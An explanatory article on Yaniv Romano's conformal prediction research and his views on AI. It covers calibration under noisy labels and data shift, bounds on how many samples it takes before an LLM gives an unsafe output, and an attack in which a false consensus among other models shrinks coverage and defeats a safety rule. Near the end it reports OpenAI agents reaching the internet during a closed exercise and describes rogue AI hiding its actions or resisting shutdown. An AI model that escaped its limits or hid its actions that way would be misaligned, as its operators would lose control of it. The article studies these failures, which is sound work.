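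Other kinds of mistakes make the sets too small. Suppose one scan in ten shows a tumour, the classifier usually gives "tumour" a low probability, and annotators mark half of the tumours as normal. The mislabelled scans get small scores when their correct labels would have given them large ones, so the calibration set contains too few large scores and the cut-off is too low. The sets then leave out "tumour" too often. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) ran simulations with ten classes and 5% of labels wrong. Random mistakes raised coverage from 90% to around 94%, while relabelling the rarest classes as the most common one lowered it below 90%.

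In regression, coverage falls when recorded values are closer to the average than the true values are, because errors then look smaller than they are. It also falls when a faulty monitor always reads too high and the model learned from its readings. In the simulations, coverage did not fall when the model learned from correct values and only the calibration readings were biased.

A crude remedy works for any kind of labelling mistake. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, running the method at 95% guarantees that the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, because they miss the annotator's label at most 5% of the time and that label is wrong at most another 5% of the time. But the user has to know the error rate, and the sets are larger than necessary if the mistakes were harmless. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) reports that ordinary calibration on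 noisy labels is often too cautious even without this remedy, and develops methods that adjust to the noise to make the sets smaller.

Romano's group took another approach for cases where the user knows which labels are corrupted or missing. Calibrating only on the examples with clean labels can fail because they may not be representative. Suppose annotators label half of the scans slowly and get only half of those right, but label the rest quickly and get them all right. The slow scans are then half of all scans but only a third of those with clean labels. If they are also harder for the model, a cut-off calibrated on the clean labels will be too low.

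*Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) corrects this with weights. Privileged information, written Z, is data that explain why labels went wrong and that exist only for past cases, such as how long the annotator took. Each clean example gets the weight

w(z) = P(label is clean) / P(label is clean | Z = z).

In the example, 75% of all labels are clean. Slow scans get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and quick scans get 0.75/1 = 0.75, which restores the slow scans to half of the total weight. The guarantee assumes that Z fully explains the corruption, so that among scans with the same Z, the clean ones are typical. It also requires the true probabilities, which the user normally has to estimate. With estimated weights the guarantee no longer applies, although coverage did not fall below the target in the paper's experiments.

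Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) address that gap in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*. They analyse how errors in the weights affect coverage and show that coverage can hold even when the weights are badly estimated. They also introduce uncertain imputation, which needs no weights and instead uses the privileged information to estimate the missing true labels.

Uncertain imputation fills in values that preserve the variation in the true labels, for instance by adding to each best estimate an error like those seen on clean examples. Best estimates alone vary less than true values, so using them would again make calibration errors look too small. If the estimate for a patient is 12 mmHg and such estimates are typically off by 4, always filling in 12 hides that variation. The 2024 results on label noise help to show that the sets produced with uncertain imputation cover the truth.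 The method works only if the privileged information predicts the true label well, whereas weighting needs it to predict which labels are corrupted. A user who can't tell which condition holds can combine the methods, and coverage is then valid as long as at least one of them is valid.

### Changing data

A calibration set goes out of date even if all its labels are correct. A hospital that buys a new scanner can no longer assume that future scans are exchangeable with last year's. It may not learn the true diagnoses for months, so it first needs a way to detect the change without labels.

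One way to detect a change is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each new scan, places a bet that would be fair if the claim were true. The gambler's wealth is called a test martingale. If nothing has changed, its expected value stays at $1, and the probability that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. Reaching $100 is therefore strong evidence of a change, and the hospital can check after every scan without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%.

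In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), Bar, Shaer and Romano use such bets to update a classifier as well as to detect change. They bet on entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the possible labels. Entropy is high when the classifier is unsure, and it can be computed without labelled data.

1. Run the classifier on held-out images from the original source and record the entropy of each output.
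2. For each new image, let u be the share of recorded entropies at or below the new one. If nothing has changed, u is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The number ε, between −2 and 2, is the size and direction of the bet, and an automatic rule adjusts it according to past results.
4. Compute a corrected value, u − (ε/2)u(1 − u), and find the recorded entropy at that quantile.
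5. Adjust the classifier slightly so that its entropy on such images moves towards that value. Only its normalization layers change, which rescale the signals inside the network.

When nothing has changed, u averages 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Suppose a new scanner makes the images blurry, the classifier becomes less sure, and u is 0.7 for every image. With ε = 1, the wealth grows by 20% each time and passes $100 after 26 images. The corrected value is 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595, so the update pushes the classifier towards its former level of confidence. If there has been no change, ε stays near zero, so the corrected value is almost the same as u and the classifier hardly changes, which is the protection the title refers to. Many earlier methods reduce entropy on every new image, which can make a classifier overconfident even when the data are the same as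 before.

The false-alarm limit is exact only if the recorded entropies describe the original source perfectly, which a finite sample doesn't do. Shaer, Bar, Drew Prinster and Romano have since worked on martingales that stay valid for one fixed set of reference examples.

The method doesn't guarantee coverage. It restores the distribution of the classifier's confidence, but a classifier can be as confident as before and wrong more often. If a new disease looks exactly like an old one on a scan, entropy won't change and the betting test won't detect the new disease. The hospital also can't keep using its old conformal cut-off with the updated classifier, because that cut-off came from the old classifier's scores.

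A method that Isaac Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 guarantees coverage for changing data when the true answers arrive soon after each prediction. For a 90% target, it might lower the working error rate α by 0.009 after every miss and raise it by 0.001 after every hit. These changes balance only if one prediction in ten is a miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% however the data change. The guarantee is for average coverage over the whole sequence of predictions, so coverage can still be poor for weeks after a sudden change. The method also can't help with diagnoses that nobody ever confirms.

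## Romano's case for guarantees and his views on advanced AI

Scarce data, bad labels and changing data are also the three problems Romano set out to solve in SafetyBounds, a project for which the European Research Council awarded him a grant in 2024. He explains why he thinks machine learning needs guarantees in his May 2025 talk and in his summary of the project, which appears in the entry *Solving the black box effect problem for machine learning* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. He argues that modern models are opaque and fail unexpectedly, that the lack of guarantees holds back uses that affect people's lives, and that a statistical layer around any model can supply those guarantees.

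### The argument for a protection layer

Romano calls the opacity of modern models the black-box effect. The models are too complex for people to follow, they learn from incomplete or mislabelled data, and people use them in changing conditions. It is hard to work out why a prediction was wrong, and even harder to know which prediction will be wrong next.

Models may be less opaque than this suggests, and some of the evidence comes from Romano's own university. According to the Technion's *AI Knows When It's Wrong, But Doesn't Correct Itself* (2025), a team led by Yonatan Belinkov found signs inside language models that an answer was wrong, even when the models gave that answer. Ynetnews' *AI Reliability Monitoring* (2026) describes tools that look for such signs while a model is writing, a major focus of Haggai Maron's group at the Technion. With a good enough detector, a doctor would know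 which predictions to distrust, which is more useful than a 90% average. But detectors make mistakes too, and someone has to measure how often. A detector's output could serve as a conformity score, so the two approaches are compatible. Conformal prediction also doesn't make a model less opaque, since the set {normal, concussion} doesn't show why the model couldn't rule out concussion.

The claim that missing guarantees hold back important uses is empirical, and the grant summary gives no example of a use that stalled for this reason. Language models came into wide use without coverage guarantees. The claim is more convincing as a view about what hospitals and companies should demand before they rely on a model. But a hospital could estimate a model's error rate without conformal prediction by testing it on a few hundred of its own patients. Conformal prediction would also let the hospital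 choose the error rate, though still only on average.

In his talk, Romano divides a system into a prediction layer, which can be any machine-learning model, and a protection layer of statistical tests around it. He says the protection layer works with finite samples, any data and any black box. "Any data" here means data from any distribution, and the two limitations he lists in the same talk show that the protection doesn't hold in every situation. The grant summary is worded less carefully, calling for tools that plug into any model and "guarantee its safety". Coverage is much narrower than safety. For example, a doctor can act on the wrong diagnosis even when the prediction set contains the right one.

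In the talk, Romano also says that synthetic data can overcome an old limit on sample size. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks calculated that a stable prediction interval for the quality of a manufactured product takes about 1,000 samples. With 15 real examples and a 90% target, however, the method from Romano's group guarantees only 81.25% coverage, so it overcomes the limit only if the synthetic data are good.

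### Bounding the time to an unsafe response

Language models are a hard test for a protection layer because they produce free text and their worst outputs can be very rare. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many times a model can answer a prompt before it gives an unsafe response. For example, someone who keeps asking for a joke that would make their grandfather laugh may get many harmless ones and then one that demeans a minority. The paper, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, came from Romano's group and had SafetyBounds funding.

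For a prompt X, let T be the position of the first response that a checking program labels unsafe. If the first 40 responses are safe and the next one isn't, T = 41. The method predicts a lower bound L(X) from the text of the prompt, and the target is

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, about nine prompts in ten should produce at least L(X) − 1 safe responses before the first unsafe one.

In the simplest case, each response to a prompt is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p = 0.001, the ideal bound at 90% is 106, because the probability of 105 safe responses in a row is 0.999^105, or just over 90%. T adds no information beyond p in this case, but it still makes sense when responses depend on one another, for instance when an attacker keeps rewording a request until the model produces an unsafe response.

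For most prompts, researchers cannot observe T. If one response in a million is unsafe, ten samples will almost certainly all be safe, and the researchers learn only that T is greater than ten. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. Statisticians call such data censored and handle them with methods known as survival analysis. Dropping the censored prompts would leave only those that quickly produced an unsafe response, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

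Doctors can't choose how long each patient survives or stays in a trial, but researchers can choose how many times to sample each prompt. Davidov and colleagues use this freedom to get the most out of a limited sampling budget:

1. Train a model to predict the quantiles of T from the prompt.
2. For each calibration prompt, take a predicted quantile somewhat above the one likely to be needed, such as the 20% quantile for a 90% target. This is the number of samples the prompt needs, up to a cap M.
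3. Decide at random whether to sample the prompt that many times or not at all.
4. For each candidate quantile level, estimate how often T falls below the predicted quantile. A prompt that had a probability of 1/2 of being in the sample counts twice, to make up for similar prompts left out.
5. Choose the highest level for which the estimated failure rate is at most α, both there and at all lower levels. The predicted quantile at that level is the bound.

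The choice in step 3 is all or nothing because anything in between wastes samples. If the candidate bound is 100, 40 safe responses don't settle whether it holds, and responses after the hundredth are irrelevant.

Prompts that need fewer samples are more likely to be chosen. Let f be the number of samples a prompt needs and π the probability of sampling it. Its weight in step 4 is 1/π, and large weights make the estimate noisy, so the method minimizes the average weight within the budget. The solution makes π proportional to 1/√f, with a maximum of 1. Suppose half the prompts need 100 samples, half need 400, and the budget averages 150 per prompt. The method samples all of the 100-sample prompts and half of the 400-sample ones, for an average of (100 + 200)/2 = 150 samples per prompt. A simpler rule would allot 150 samples to every prompt on average. It can't use more than 100 on a 100-sample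 prompt, so it leaves part of the budget unused and samples only 37.5% of the 400-sample prompts.

Researchers must fix these probabilities before they see any responses. If they gave extra samples to prompts that had begun to look suspicious, the estimate would no longer be valid.

The resulting guarantee has some slack. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least 1 − α minus

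√((2γ² + 5) · log(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. For 20,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the slack is about 3 percentage points if γ = 1 but 18 points if γ = 10. The cap M limits γ. It also means that no prompt can get a bound above M, however safe it is.

The main experiment used 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how readily language models produce toxic text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, completed the first half of each sentence, and the classifier Detoxify judged whether the result was toxic. The target coverage was 90%. Uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary. A naive method that chose the number of samples regardless of the prompt gave invalid and erratic bounds when the budget was small. The optimized method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and its bounds rose as the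 budget grew.

The experiment needed about 30 million responses even for this small model. About 25 million of them, 500 for each of about 50,000 prompts, were used to train the quantile model and aren't counted in the calibration budget. Once the system is trained, though, a new prompt needs only one query to the quantile model and no sampling.

A company could use the bounds to set usage limits or to check risky prompts more strictly. But coverage is again marginal, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for their high or low bounds, such as those a company checks less strictly because their bounds are highest. The guarantee also depends on how Detoxify classifies toxicity and on new prompts coming from the same source as the old ones. The cap was below 2,400 throughout the experiment, whereas a prompt with a one-in-a-million risk has an ideal bound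 of about 105,000, so the method provides little information about the very rare failures that motivated it.

### When a model sees other models' answers

A language model's output can also change because of what else it reads. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, a September paper from outside Romano's group, Hu and Su (2026) tested how this affects coverage. They calibrated four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. The conformity score was one minus the probability of the right answer. They then added an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

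With a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when they saw the false consensus. Coverage was about 94% when the other models disagreed with one another or were all correct.

Hu and Su illustrate the effect with made-up numbers. Suppose calibration keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.42, and a model working alone assigns the right answer a probability of 0.55. After the model reads the other answers to the same question, the right answer's probability drops to 0.25 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.70. The prediction set then contains only the wrong answer.

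The exchangeability assumption fails. The questions still come from the same source, but the scores no longer come from the same distribution because the model's output now depends on messages that were absent during calibration. A standard correction for distribution shift gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which changes nothing here because the questions already match. Treating the messages as part of the input doesn't help either, since an attacker can change them at will, so there is no fixed distribution to correct for.

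Hu and Su also combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the questions it was least sure of among those it normally covered. Overall coverage was still 76%, but coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%. They tested a safety rule under which a system acts alone if its prediction set has one answer and otherwise asks a person. The false consensus turned the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong on some questions. In 12% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the figure was 71%.

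Romano's 2020 classification method avoided these failures, but only because its sets contained nearly all four possible answers every time. Calibrating with the false consensus present restored 90% coverage, but developers would have to anticipate the attack to do this. This calibration also enlarged the average set from 2.4 answers to 3.1, and the system acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under normal conditions.

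The experiments used invented conversations rather than a working multi-agent system, and results varied a lot between models. When each model was calibrated separately, Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% coverage while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. Still, the results weaken the claim that a protection layer can make any model reliable. The layer can be added to any model, but its guarantee applies only in conditions like those used for calibration.

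### Checking results that people could not produce

Romano's public comments about AI are mostly hopeful. In a January 2026 piece for the Israeli news site Ynet, quoted in the Technion's *Prof. Yaniv Romano, Member of the Young Israeli Academy* (2026), he described his research group's dream of "a world where artificial intelligence will reveal the truth to us".

By the summer he was more concerned with how people would know that it was the truth. On 27 July 2026 he told The Jerusalem Post that AI might have reached the singularity. He was responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just used the word for the point at which AI becomes better than people at solving problems, though it often refers to runaway self-improvement. Romano's example was a mathematics problem that ChatGPT had solved and that nobody without specialist training could have. This is weak evidence that AI had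 overtaken the specialists, although mathematical results in the following months made his view look much stronger.

Romano considered verification the bigger problem. People can usually find a mistake in code or in a simple task. But models can now generate thousands of results that would take the best mathematicians years, and he said checking them takes even longer. He called this checking a heavier burden than building the models.

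He also worried that people would rely on AI as a child relies on a parent, and lose the ability to check its answers. AI companies employ leading mathematicians to verify their models' results, and Romano asked whom they would hire in ten or twenty years if today's students let AI think for them. He wanted universities to keep their old standards, a point the Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) repeated in September.

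Romano's own methods can't do this checking, because calibration needs past cases with known answers and unsolved problems have none. Even with a valid 90% guarantee, mathematicians wouldn't know which tenth of the results was wrong.

On 6 October that year, OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts to work through in a single release, much as Romano had feared. An unreleased model had written them, and they contained results on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is only 0.4%, but nobody could have read them all in a day. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

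The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, showed that checking can also be quick. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could read that much, but the Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what its members checked:

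1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers by different programmers accepted it, including two that come with a proof of their own reliability.

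One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

For results in this form, Romano was wrong about the burden. Finding a proof may take years, but computers can quickly check a formal one by applying fixed rules to each step. His worry about lost skills holds up better. Someone still has to know enough mathematics to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, nobody yet understood the proof that the computers had accepted. Many other results, such as a diagnosis of concussion from a scan, can't take this form because no set of formal rules can confirm them.

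### What an AI system can reach

Romano spoke to The Jerusalem Post again on 15 September 2026, after Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had publicly discussed the risks of AI. In the article, *Technion professor encouraged by OpenAI, Anthropic's willingness to control AI*, he welcomed their openness and the steps they were taking. He thought AI's long-term effects were hard to predict but was optimistic, because more capable models could solve problems that had seemed out of reach a few months earlier.

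The interview also covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents got internet access during a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to be closed. Romano explained that people usually call an AI "rogue" when it does something its operators didn't intend or allow, such as hiding its actions or interfering with an attempt to stop it. He said this doesn't require malice, since a system can do unexpected harm while pursuing the goal it was given.

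Romano thinks the danger depends largely on what the system can access and how well its operators enforce the limits. A system that can move money, read sensitive information or control critical infrastructure can do much more damage than one that can't. An agent that gets online still runs on its original servers, but it can act elsewhere, as people do over the internet. He noted that some protections had already proved too weak.

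Limits on access work differently from the statistical protection he develops in his research. A coverage guarantee allows errors in a chosen share of cases, without specifying which ones. If an agent can transfer money, a single error may be too many, but blocking its access to the bank account prevents every such transfer for as long as the block holds.
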